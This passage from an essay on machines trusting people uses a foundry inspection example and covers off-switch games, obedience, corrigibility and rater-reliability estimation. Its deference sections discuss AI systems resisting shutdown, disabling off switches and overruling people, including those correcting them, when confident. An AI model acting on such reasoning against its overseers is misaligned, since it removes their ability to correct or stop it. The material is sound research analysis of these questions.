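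The software's lack of a stake also makes it hard to apply the idea of benevolence to the inspector. Benevolence in the management definition, like Baier's good will, is directed at the trustor, and it makes sense to want to do good only to something that can be better or worse off. Centeio Jorge and her co-authors needed a version of benevolence that an agent could observe, so they measure it by whether a teammate helps others with their tasks. An inspector who stays late to label extra images for the software would score well. This is useful information about willingness, but it probably shows good will towards the foundry, or towards the colleagues who maintain the program.

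*Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021), which offers a theory of people's trust in robots, describes vulnerability in terms any physical system could satisfy. It uses *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it then senses. A robot that gets prompt feedback from several senses has more empowerment, and so more to lose, than one that cannot see or whose signals arrive late. A mobile robot that follows a person's directions down a staircase could end up on its side at the bottom, with almost no empowerment left. The robot has something at stake in the sense that the person's mistake can destroy its ability to act. A sceptic could reply that the same is true of a car with a careless driver. The loss is bad for the robot itself, and not just for its owner, only if the robot has welfare, and measuring its control cannot show whether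 it does.

Philosophers have written more about trusting robots than about robots that trust. The encyclopedia lists Mark Coeckelbergh's 2012 work on trust in robots alongside work on trust in governments and in science, and adds that most philosophers would accept these as forms of trust only if they share important features with trust between people. If that standard applies to trustees, it should also apply to trustors. The castings software has some of these features. It relies on a particular person for a particular task, based on estimates of skill and willingness, and it can leave the person some discretion. But it has no stake in the outcome and does not hold the inspector to any obligation. It is reasonable to conclude that the software has the part of trust that consists in judging people, and that the other parts belong to the foundry.

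### Emotion-like states in language models

The argument against machine trust depends on the system having no emotions. The castings software clearly has none, but language models can produce sentences that express hurt, warmth or suspicion, and researchers can look inside a model for patterns of activity that correspond to such emotions. They can also strengthen or weaken a pattern and see whether the model's answers change. How much such a pattern bears on trust depends on what it does in the model.

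A model could have an internal representation of betrayal simply because it has to understand stories. It cannot continue a story about Judas sensibly without something that distinguishes betrayal from bad luck. This would be a representation of other people's emotions, not evidence that the model has emotions of its own. A fluent complaint about being lied to is not evidence either, since the human writing used to train models contains many such complaints.

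A pattern would be more relevant if it changed how the model dealt with a person. Suppose a language model works with the inspector and learns that they invented a test result. An internal state then makes the model read their later reports less charitably and ask for evidence, and it stops doing so only after they give an explanation. Jones describes trust as optimism that restricts the inferences people draw, and this state would similarly restrict or widen the model's inferences. Someone who thinks attitudes are whatever plays the right role in an agent's thinking should then say that the model has the relevant kind of attitude, but someone who thinks an attitude of trust has to involve felt emotion will say that finding such a state only makes the word "emotion" more ambiguous.

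Schoeller and colleagues describe feelings in purely computational terms. In their framework, an organism constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce its errors. It holds that people feel good when their errors fall faster than they expected, and bad when errors rise unexpectedly. Suppose the castings software makes 20 wrong decisions in a week and expects to make 18 the next. Making 12 would correspond to a good feeling, and making 24 to a bad one. A few lines of code could compute the difference between expected and actual errors and use it to adjust how heavily the software relies on the inspector.

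This doesn't show that those few lines feel anything. The theory is about how feelings arise in people, and a machine can compute the quantity that accompanies a feeling without having the feeling. Even if the software did feel bad in a bad week, it would feel equally bad whether the inspector had cheated or the lens was dirty, because the signal reflects only that things are going worse than expected. Feeling betrayed, or even let down, also requires thinking that a particular person owed you something and failed to deliver it. So a machine could have real feelings and still fail Baier's test. On Hawley's account, a machine with no feelings could qualify as a trustor if it had beliefs about what people have committed themselves to. Research on emotion-like states is directly relevant to Holton's version of the argument, but much less relevant to the others than one might expect.

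### What depends on the answer

Whether the software can trust anyone has practical consequences for the foundry, starting with blame. An inspector who passes castings without examining them wrongs the foundry, the customers and the colleagues who vouched for the work. If the software has no stake and no grounds to feel let down, the inspector has not wronged it and owes it no apology. Similarly, if the software accepts verdicts it should have checked, people may say that it "trusted the wrong person", but this hides the fact that people chose the acceptable error rate and decided how many castings to cut open.

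The word "trust" does most harm when a system reports a lack of it. Most people do not mind if a colleague goes to someone else because they are busy, but they mind a great deal being distrusted for no good reason. According to a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020), calling someone untrustworthy impugns their character, whereas noticing that they cannot be relied on for something, such as being gregarious at parties, need not insult them. Software that sends a casting for a second opinion because the inspector misses 8 percent of faint internal flaws is declining to rely on the inspector. If the screen then displays "trust: low", a manager may read it as a judgement of the inspector's honesty, which the software never assessed.

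The inspector can have good reason to complain about a machine's low estimate of them, even if the software holds no attitude towards them and it is hard to see how it could insult them. The encyclopedia describes how negative stereotypes lead people to distrust whole groups, and the harms of misplaced distrust it lists include dishonouring the people concerned and depriving others of what they know. Software can produce both effects without any ill will. If it gives a newly hired inspector a low starting value because earlier inspectors from the same agency did badly, it will keep overruling someone who may be excellent. That treatment is unfair, and the complaint should go to the foundry, which chose to judge newcomers that way and can change it. Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, warns more generally that giving machines the power to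 trust or distrust people could harm individuals or undermine their autonomy, and lists social exclusion and inequality among the risks.

The philosophy also affects how to build such a system. Some theorists, including Jones in her later work, hold that a trustworthy person treats someone's counting on them as a reason to come through. On this view, trusting people can encourage them to be reliable, which merely estimating their reliability does not do. Parents, for example, may lend a teenager the car in the hope that this will make the teenager more responsible. An inspector may not feel motivated in this way by a program that has nothing to lose. The motivation should come from the people behind the program, so it would help if the screen displayed a message that nobody will check this casting again before it goes into a lorry's brakes.

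Making the software say that it feels let down would help much less, and might well be dishonest. It would encourage the inspector to feel guilty towards something they cannot hurt, and draw their attention away from the lorry driver. A plainer design reports what the software has worked out: the kind of casting, the estimated error rate, how many checked verdicts the estimate rests on, and whom to ask if the inspector thinks it is wrong.

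## When deferring to a person is the better choice

An estimate of the inspector's error rate is useful only if the software has a rule for acting on it. Decision theory can supply a rule based on what the foundry stands to gain or lose from each choice. Researchers usually start with a small game. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or press the switch. It aims to benefit the person but is uncertain whether the action would do so.

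### The game with castings

In the foundry, acting means shipping a casting, switching off means scrapping it, and deferring means letting the inspector decide. Suppose that shipping a sound casting is worth +10 to the foundry, shipping a cracked one is worth −10, and scrapping either is worth 0. The software estimates a probability p that the casting is sound. The inspector rejects a sound casting with probability e and passes a cracked one with the same probability.

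If the software ships the casting without asking, the foundry gains 10 with probability p and loses 10 with probability 1 − p. The expected value, which is the average result over many such castings, is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).

If the software defers, the foundry gains 10 when the casting is sound and the inspector passes it, and loses 10 when it is cracked and the inspector passes it anyway. Everything else goes to scrap. The expected value is

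10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

The software should defer exactly when the inspector is less likely to be wrong than it is. If p is above one half, the software's best choice without help is to ship, and its chance of being wrong is 1 − p. Deferring beats shipping when p − e is greater than 2p − 1, which means when e is less than 1 − p. If p is below one half, the software would scrap the casting without help, and its chance of being wrong is p. Deferring is then better when e is less than p.

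| Expected value per casting | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ship without asking | 2 | 8 |
| Defer, e = 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Defer, e = 0.05 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Defer, e = 0.2 | 4 | 7 |
| Defer, e = 0.4 | 2 | 5 |

At p = 0.6, deferring is better if the inspector's error rate is below 40 percent, but at p = 0.9 the rate must be below 10 percent. Deferring to an inspector who is wrong one time in five would therefore reduce errors on castings where p = 0.6 and increase them where p = 0.9.

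The arithmetic is the same as in the original game, although the robot there is uncertain about what the person wants and the software here is uncertain about a piece of metal. With a perfect inspector, deferring is worth 10p, which is more than shipping yields unless p is exactly 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for them is never worse than acting. They also prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if the robot is very confident.

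*The Off-Switch Game* then considers people who make mistakes, and assumes that they err more often when little is at stake. Deferring to the person is then no longer guaranteed to be the better choice. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has no idea, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

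### Why confidence erodes deference

An inspector can help only by catching cracked castings that the software would have shipped, and can do harm only by rejecting sound ones. As p rises, there are fewer cracked castings to catch and more sound ones to reject by mistake. At p = 0.9, ten of every 100 castings are cracked and 90 are sound. An inspector with a 20 percent error rate catches eight of the cracked ones, which saves the foundry 80, and rejects 18 of the sound ones, which costs it 180. At p = 0.6, an inspector with the same 20 percent error rate catches 32 of 40 cracked castings and rejects 12 of 60 sound ones, so the foundry saves 320 and loses 120.

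What a mistake costs also matters. Let G be the gain from shipping a sound casting and C the loss from shipping a cracked one. When the software would otherwise ship, deferring is better if

e / (1 − e) < (1 − p)C / pG.

When G and C are equal, this reduces to the earlier rule. If the castings go into lorry brakes and a cracked one costs 100, then at p = 0.95 the foundry should defer to any inspector with an error rate below about 34 percent, compared with 5 percent when the stakes are equal. A confident machine therefore has most reason to defer when a wrong action would do great damage and stopping would lose little.

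Engineers could try to preserve deference by making the software less confident than its evidence warrants. If they capped p at 0.8, it would defer to anyone with an error rate below 20 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the software less useful. They conclude that an underconfident agent is ineffective, although an overconfident one is hard to correct. For example, if a casting has a 98 percent chance of being sound and the inspector errs 15 percent of the time, the capped software would defer, which is worth 8.3, even though shipping is worth 9.6. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from exaggerated uncertainty grew with the number of options it had.

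### When the model of the person is wrong

The rule assumes that the software has the right values for p and e. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when it doesn't. In the paper's model, a person gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot infers from them what the person values. The paper defines *obedience* as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the *autonomy advantage* as how much more reward it earns on average than a robot that follows every order.

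If the robot's model of the person is correct, the autonomy advantage (what the robot gains by departing from orders instead of always obeying) is never negative, and it is positive unless the person always gives the best order. The worse the person's orders, the more the robot eventually gains, but the gain takes longer to appear because bad orders are poor evidence of what the person wants. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned and grew more confident, until it followed only the orders that were in fact best.

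However, Milli and colleagues think a robot's model of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly be incorrect. They compared the ideal robot, which starts with prior beliefs about what people want and updates them, with a simpler one that picks whichever preferences make the person's past orders most probable. Being wrong about how error-prone the person is does not change the simpler robot's actions, but it may change the ideal robot's.

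Leaving out something that the person cares about is much worse. Suppose the foundry's inspector rejects cracked castings and those rough enough to wear out a brake seal, but the software's records have no entry for roughness. Out of 100 castings, the inspector misjudges three for cracks and rejects another 12 for roughness, so the records show 15 mistakes instead of three. At p = 0.9, where the limit is 10 percent, the software would stop deferring and ship the rough castings because its designers had forgotten a defect that the inspector knew about.

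In the simulations, a robot that lacked relevant features was less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary but still eventually gained the full autonomy advantage. It is therefore safer for a robot's model of what people might care about to include too many features than too few.

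Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. If the simpler robot has seen only one order, it should follow that order in almost every case, because some set of preferences will usually make it sensible. So the robot obeys everything for an initial period, which was ten orders in the simulation, and checks whether it would have followed each order had it seen no others. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks something, and it keeps obeying. This robot did better than the version without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they were not. The simulated people were formulas whose errors followed a known pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that real people's errors don't. They recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

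### When each side knows something the other does not

A person who reasons perfectly may still lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the original game so that the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. In its main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

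| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person doesn't know which kind of code it has. They refuse on version 1.0, where the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and approve on version 2.0, where the average is positive. The expected payoff is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, where the worst outcome is a loss of 1. No other pair of strategies does as well. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

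Deferring always works if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and the assistant never needs to ask if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues show that the assistant can do best by deferring less to a better-informed person. They add a version 1.1 to the example and change the payoffs. When the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking, for a payoff of 1. When the person can see the whole number, the assistant does best by running one kind of code without asking, and the payoff rises to 4/3.

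This happens because the person learns something from being asked. If the assistant asks only about one kind of code, the person can tell from the question which kind it is. The better-informed person can make good use of that, so it becomes worthwhile for the assistant to ask less often. This needs some coordination, but the odd results also occur when the person ignores what the question reveals.

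A foundry's inspector might know that an order is for lorry brakes, while the software has an image of a flaw deep inside the metal. If the software defers without sharing the image, the inspector has to decide without the most important evidence. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is a best strategy in which it always defers. The foundry should therefore show the inspector the image before concluding that the inspector's judgement is poor. But it should not assume that partly improving communication will lead the software to defer more, because Garber and colleagues also construct games in which letting the AI send one more kind of message takes it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

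These constructed examples each involve a single decision in which asking has no downside, and the paper does not establish how often such situations arise. They do show that a low rate of deference does not necessarily mean the machine rates the person poorly, since it can also mean that nobody gave the person the facts.

### Listening is not deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the robot's reason to wait with a theorem about free information that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that if you have to choose between several options and can get free information first, the expected value of learning and then choosing is at least as high as that of choosing now. This is because the option that looked best beforehand is still available whatever you learn, so you will switch only if the information makes another option look better.

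Good's theorem guarantees that listening to someone does no harm, but it doesn't guarantee the same for deferring. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that someone who defers gives up the option of ignoring the answer. If p = 0.9 and an inspector has an error rate of 20 percent, the inspector would reject 18 sound castings and eight cracked ones out of 100, so a rejected casting still has a 69 percent chance of being sound. Software that was free to overrule the inspector would ship it anyway and average 8 per casting, the same as if it had never asked. Software that deferred would scrap it and average 7.

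In Neth's example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so Rob is 90 percent confident she wants it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking and then obeying is worth 40.5 on average if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. But she might mislead Rob, perhaps because she is deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. If the chance that Rob gets the wrong answer is above about 1.2 percent, Rob does better by booking without asking.

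That limit is far below the 10 percent for the castings at the same level of confidence because the stakes are different. If Alice wants the hotel, it is worth 45 to her on average, and if she doesn't, she loses only 5. With G = 45 and C = 5, the formula for unequal stakes gives the same 1.2 percent. Neth notes that making Rob more confident can make the limit arbitrarily small.

Good's theorem also has conditions that a real machine may not meet. The machine has to maximise expected value and be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly on what it learns. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Exact updating takes so much computation that a practical system will at best approximate it, and a system that gives any probability to updating incorrectly should turn down free information in some situations.

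Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer when Alice's answers are unreliable, provided Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But designers were attracted to the off-switch game because they did not trust themselves to write down human preferences correctly, and a robot that always deferred would have made up for their mistakes. If people's answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, which are presumably as hard to get right as the preferences themselves.

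### Letting someone else decide every question

So far the software has chosen whether to defer about one casting at given prices. Philosophers have also asked when you should let someone else decide every question. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose that you defer to an expert when you would rather base any decision on the expert's opinions than on your own. They liken this to giving someone power of attorney. It requires your opinions to meet a condition they call *total trust*, which they prove is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

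Their proposal replaces a principle called Reflection, which asks you to adopt whatever opinions the expert turns out to have. Reflection fails when experts are modest, meaning they aren't certain that their own opinions are the ones to follow. Supposing that a particular set of opinions is the expert's makes you certain of something the expert doubts, so your opinions no longer match. Reflection would therefore make it impossible to defer to an excellent inspector who has some doubts about being the best judge. A popular repair of Reflection is too permissive, because under it you can count as deferring to someone you know gets things backwards.

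Total trust does not require copying the other person's opinions. Suppose the inspector gives a probability instead of a verdict, and rates half of the castings 90 percent likely to be sound and the other half 20 percent. Of the first half, 95 percent are sound, and of the second, 10 percent. The inspector is too cautious in both cases. The software cannot tell the two halves apart and rates every casting 52.5 percent. If prices are such that shipping pays only above a 70 percent chance of soundness, the software would scrap everything, while the inspector would ship the good half. If shipping pays only above 92 percent, both would scrap everything, and the foundry loses nothing by letting the inspector decide. The same holds at any other price. (The foundry could do better still by correcting the inspector's figures, but the inspector is never a worse guide than the software.)

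An inspector who only stamps castings "cracked" or "sound" can't earn this kind of trust so easily. If the software gives a casting a probability p = 0.9 of being sound and the inspector has an error rate of 5 percent, deferring is the better choice when the stakes are equal but not when they are as lopsided as in the hotel example. Suppose the inspector is no more accurate but can also see the software's estimate and knows the stakes. They would give a casting that looks cracked to them a 32 percent chance of being sound, and they would ship it if a sound one gained 45 and a cracked one lost only 5. The foundry could then leave the decision to them with either set of stakes.

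Dorst and colleagues also describe local deference, which covers only certain questions. For example, you might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about other subjects. Local deference is enough in the foundry, because the inspector doesn't need to be trusted on unrelated questions such as the price of steel.

### Should deference depend on the estimate?

Under all of these theories, the software should defer only while it estimates that the inspector's error rate is within the limit. Above that limit, the same calculation favours overruling the inspector. Software that can judge people therefore has a reason to disregard some of them, possibly including people trying to correct a fault in the software.

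An AI system can also defer to people regardless of how reliable it judges them to be. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a *corrigible* system as one that goes along with whatever its creators see as a correction, even though rational agents have reason by default to resist being shut down or changed. This definition doesn't depend on how often the creators are wrong. The paper analyses how to make a system shut down safely when somebody presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press, according to the abstract quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2014). A machine that does nothing would be easy to switch off but useless. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's statement of the problem therefore also requires that the system otherwise pursue its goals competently.

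The best argument for unconditional deference is that the machine's confidence may be part of the fault. Suppose the software puts p at 0.98 for castings made of a new alloy, when only 80 percent of them are sound. The inspector's error rate, e, is 10 percent. The software calculates that shipping is worth 9.6 and deferring 8.8, so it overrules the inspector. In fact, shipping is worth 6 and deferring 7. The software overrules the better judge because of an error that the inspector could have corrected. The estimate of e can go wrong for the same reason. If the software scored the inspector against its own opinion instead of against castings that somebody had cut open, it would count every correct objection as a mistake.

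Those who favour conditional deference can fairly argue that, for ordinary castings, the engineers should fix the software's confidence. If its 98 percent were accurate, always deferring to this inspector would cost the foundry 0.8 per casting, which adds up over thousands of castings. But if the figure is accurate for some alloys and really means 80 percent for others, and nobody knows which, the foundry should defer unless the figure is accurate for more than about 56 percent of the castings. For brake castings, where a cracked one costs 100, deferring to this inspector is better for both kinds of alloy. Neth makes a similar point about AI systems that could change the world irreversibly, where a single failure to defer could be catastrophic. The case for unconditional deference is strongest where mistakes are serious and hard for the system itself to detect.

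Deferring also has drawbacks that no adjustment of the software's confidence would remove. Milli and colleagues object that a robot that follows every order can never do better than the person giving the orders. They add that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Similarly, the software should not defer to an inspector who has fallen asleep with a hand on the "pass" button.

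It is also unclear how to build a machine that defers unconditionally. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares and his co-authors achieved was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off, which is weaker than having a positive reason to leave the switch working. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, describes a version of the problem in which pressing a button switches an AI from one set of goals to another. The AI should preserve the button and neither prevent nor cause its use, which the entry calls an open problem that is harder than it sounds. Uncertainty about human preferences does give a robot a positive reason to accept correction, but that reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident, so it can't guarantee deference.

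The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different people. "Corrigibility" (Soares et al.) is about a system's creators, who want to stop it or change how it works. The inspector is a colleague who gives verdicts on castings. The foundry can let the software weigh those verdicts by their accuracy and still require it to stop, without any calculation, when a manager or engineer tells it to. The off-switch game doesn't show this distinction because the same person approves the action and holds the switch. The distinction can be unclear in practice, for example when an inspector stops the whole production line over one suspicious casting. It would be sensible for the software to treat that as a correction rather than a verdict to be weighed, since a needless stop does much less harm than shipping a batch of cracked brakes.

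A low estimate of the inspector's reliability also need not lead to overruling them, because the software can use it to decide whether to ask somebody else. The casting rejected by the inspector with a 20 percent error rate still had a 69 percent chance of being sound. At the original stakes, shipping it over the inspector's objection is worth about 3.8. If a second inspector errs only 5 percent of the time, makes different mistakes from the first, and charges 1 for a look, letting the second inspector decide is worth about 5.4 after the fee, so the foundry does better in this case by asking them than by letting the software decide.

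A car on an icy road can't wait for a second opinion from another driver the way castings can wait on a shelf, so its designers have to decide beforehand whose commands it will obey. They can give control to the adult owner and keep it from the child without having the car estimate every driver's error rate and overrule those who score badly.

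## Estimating a person's reliability from past work

To follow the deference rule, the software needs an estimate of the inspector's error rate, and the obvious source is the inspector's past verdicts. If somebody has cut the castings open, the software can count the inspector's mistakes. Otherwise, it can compare the verdicts of several inspectors who judged the same castings. More ambitious methods predict how people will do at work they have never tried, or judge them by whether their choices make sense.

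### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose the foundry cuts open 20 castings and finds that the inspector judged 18 of them correctly. That is 90 percent, but 20 castings are weak evidence, so the software should also track how uncertain the estimate is. It can describe the inspector's accuracy with a *Beta distribution*, a curve over all values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. Before any checks, a and b are both 1 and the curve is flat, so every accuracy is equally likely. Each correct verdict adds 1 to a, and each wrong one adds 1 to b.

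After the 20 checks, the distribution is Beta(19, 3). Its mean is a / (a + b), or 19/22, which is about 0.86. This is lower than 0.90 because the flat starting curve counts as one extra correct verdict and one extra wrong one. There is a 95 percent probability that the inspector's accuracy is between 0.70 and 0.97, so the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 30 percent.

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this method for rating traders in online markets. In the paper's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give an expected success rate of 0.8. Unlike the weighted score described earlier, the two counts show how much evidence the rating is based on.

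The decision to defer on a single casting depends only on the mean error rate, because the value of deferring falls linearly as the error rate rises. The interval helps the foundry decide whether to check more castings. If the limit for deferring is an error rate of 40 percent, the whole interval is below it. If the limit is 10 percent, the mean of 14 percent is too high, but the true rate could easily be below the limit, so more checks might change the decision.

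A single accuracy figure can also hide a weakness. Suppose 16 of the 20 castings were sound and the inspector judged all 16 correctly, but missed two of the four cracked ones. Counting the two kinds separately gives an expected accuracy of 0.94 on sound castings and 0.50 on cracked ones. The interval for cracked castings is wide, from 0.15 to 0.85, because the foundry has seen this inspector judge only four of them, and those are the castings it cares about most.

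### Forgetting old evidence

If the inspector gets five more castings wrong, the distribution becomes Beta(19, 8). The mean falls to 0.70 and the interval runs from 0.52 to 0.86. The estimate moves this far because the record is short. With 180 correct verdicts out of 200, the same five errors would lower the mean only from 0.90 to 0.87. But an inspector with a constant 10 percent error rate would make five errors in a row only once in 100,000 tries, so something has probably changed, such as the inspector's eyesight or the lighting.

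The Beta model misses this because it ignores the order of the verdicts. ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) call it static because it assumes that a person's probability of success never changes. Jøsang and Ismail add a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1. Before recording a new verdict, the software multiplies both old counts by this factor, so each verdict counts for less as it ages. With a factor of 0.9, the total never exceeds the equivalent of 10 verdicts, and with 0.98 it never exceeds 50. The table shows the effect for an inspector with a long record of 90 percent accuracy.

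| Treatment of old verdicts | Estimated accuracy | After five errors in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all 200 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Forgetting factor 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Forgetting factor 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Forgetting old results quickly makes the estimate unstable. With a factor of 0.9, two unlucky errors in a row would lower a steady inspector's estimate from 0.83 to 0.69. Jøsang and Ismail suggest setting the factor according to how fast the person is likely to change, but the foundry would have to guess that rate.

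### Comparing judges when nobody knows the truth

Each of these checks destroys a casting. Doctors have a similar problem with medical records, where the true answer is often unavailable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers, if several observers judge the same cases. According to the documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistics, Dawid and Skene applied the method to what doctors say about patient histories.

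The method starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate each judge's error rate. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current error rates to work out how likely each casting is to be cracked.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate each inspector's error rate again.

The software repeats the steps until the figures stop changing. In the full method, each judge has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often they give each verdict for each true condition. The table requires two numbers per judge if castings are only cracked or sound, but 20 if there are five grades. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full version often fits chance patterns in a small data set, and also describes a version with one error rate per judge.

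Suppose inspectors A, B and C judge the same ten castings, and we use the version of the method that gives each inspector a single error rate. For simplicity, assume that half of all castings are cracked. The inspectors all agree on five of the ten. A is outvoted on one, B on one, and C on three. Measured against the majority, the error rate is 10 percent each for A and B and 30 percent for C.

For the first step, a verdict of "cracked" from an inspector with error rate e multiplies the odds of a crack by (1 − e)/e, and a verdict of "sound" divides them by the same amount. A verdict from A or B therefore changes the odds by a factor of 9, and one from C by a factor of about 2.3. When A and B say "cracked" and C says "sound", the odds of a crack are 9 × 9 / 2.3, or about 35 to 1. When A disagrees with B and C, the verdicts of A and B cancel out, leaving only C's, so the majority has only a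 70 percent chance of being right.

| Who disagrees | Castings | Majority right, first round | Majority right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A alone | 1 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| B alone | 1 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| C alone | 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In the second step, the software adds up the probabilities that each inspector was wrong on each casting. A has 0.70 expected errors from the casting where A disagreed with both B and C, 0.30 from the one where A sided with C against B, and about 0.11 from the other eight, for a total of 1.11 in ten castings. C's total is about 3.54. The new error rates are 11 percent for A and B and 35 percent for C. Further rounds leave A and B at 11 percent and move C to 37 percent.

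This method can favor one judge's verdict over the majority's. If A had an error rate of 2 percent and B and C had 30 percent each, A would be right about 90 percent of the time when B and C both disagreed with A. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method over majority voting when the judges make different kinds of mistakes.

### When judges make the same mistake

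Suppose the foundry cuts open all ten castings. A and B trained together, and both learned to mistake the shadow of a mould seam for a crack. C was right on the three castings where C disagreed with them, and the majority was right on the other seven. C therefore made no mistakes, while A and B were each wrong four times. The method gave the only perfect inspector the worst score and assigned 97 percent confidence to each of the three shared mistakes.

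This can happen because the method assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the true condition is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes this as the model's key assumption, and *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds that the model also assumes that each judge's behaviour is constant. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation Tasks* (2023) calls the approach "a popularity contest for labels". If A and B did err independently, their agreement would be good evidence of a crack. More castings would not help, because a thousand castings with the same pattern of disagreement would give the same error rates, only with more apparent precision.

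Some shared errors occur because a casting is hard for everyone to judge. An extension called GLAD gives each judge an ability score and each item an ease score, and calculates the probability of a correct verdict as 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease)). An inspector with an ability of 2 is right 88 percent of the time when the ease is 1, but only 55 percent when it is 0.1. GLAD can therefore account for flaws so faint that everyone is guessing. It can't represent the mistake about the mould seam, which A and B make but C does not, because it gives each inspector only a single ability score.

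The software could serve as another judge, but if engineers trained it on A's old verdicts, it may also have learned to mistake seams for cracks. Cutting open even one of the three castings on which C disagreed would be more useful. The method also requires most judges to do better than chance, since the figures above are equally consistent with A and B being wrong 89 percent of the time and C 63 percent.

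### Raters who train language models

Companies that build language models have a similar problem with the people who rate their models' answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters compare pairs of answers, and engineers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Some raters are careless, and others disagree for good reasons. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a training method that alternates between estimating each rater's confusion matrix and inferring the hidden "true" preference. The method then gives more weight in training to the more reliable comparisons.

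This extends the 1979 idea well beyond medical records. There are facts about a patient's history, and a casting is either cracked or not. But according to the paper, annotators disagree most on controversial or subjective topics, and those are the topics where a single true preference is least plausible. If A and B like long answers and C likes short ones, the calculation will give C a high error rate for having a minority taste. Weighting by reliability would then train the model to ignore the preferences of people like C.

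*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) instead treats inconsistency among annotators as a sign that the recorded preferences may not be valid. This is a useful correction, because a rater who answers inconsistently may have no settled preference to report.

*E³mo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand emotion, estimates a separate reliability for each annotator on each emotional dimension. The same person can therefore score high on judging how pleasant an emotion is and low on judging how intense it is. Each reliability starts at 0.5, and a Beta prior keeps the estimate stable when an annotator has made few comparisons. The paper describes the results as model estimates, not independent measures of accuracy. The same caution applies to the 1979 method's scores, which measure how well a judge's verdicts fit the model.

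### Carrying trust over to new tasks

The foundry cannot use any of these methods to predict how an inspector who has only checked brackets will do with brake parts. *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by describing tasks and people on the same scales. Each task requires certain capabilities, each at a level between 0 and 1. The system represents a person's unknown level of each capability with a lower and an upper limit, and treats every value in between as equally likely.

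Trust is the probability that the person meets all the requirements. For one capability, with lower limit l, upper limit u and requirement r, this probability is 1 if r is no higher than l, 0 if r is at least u, and (u − r) / (u − l) in between. The system assumes the capabilities are independent and multiplies their probabilities. In the basic version, when a task's requirement is between the limits, a success raises the lower limit to that requirement and a failure reduces the upper limit to it.

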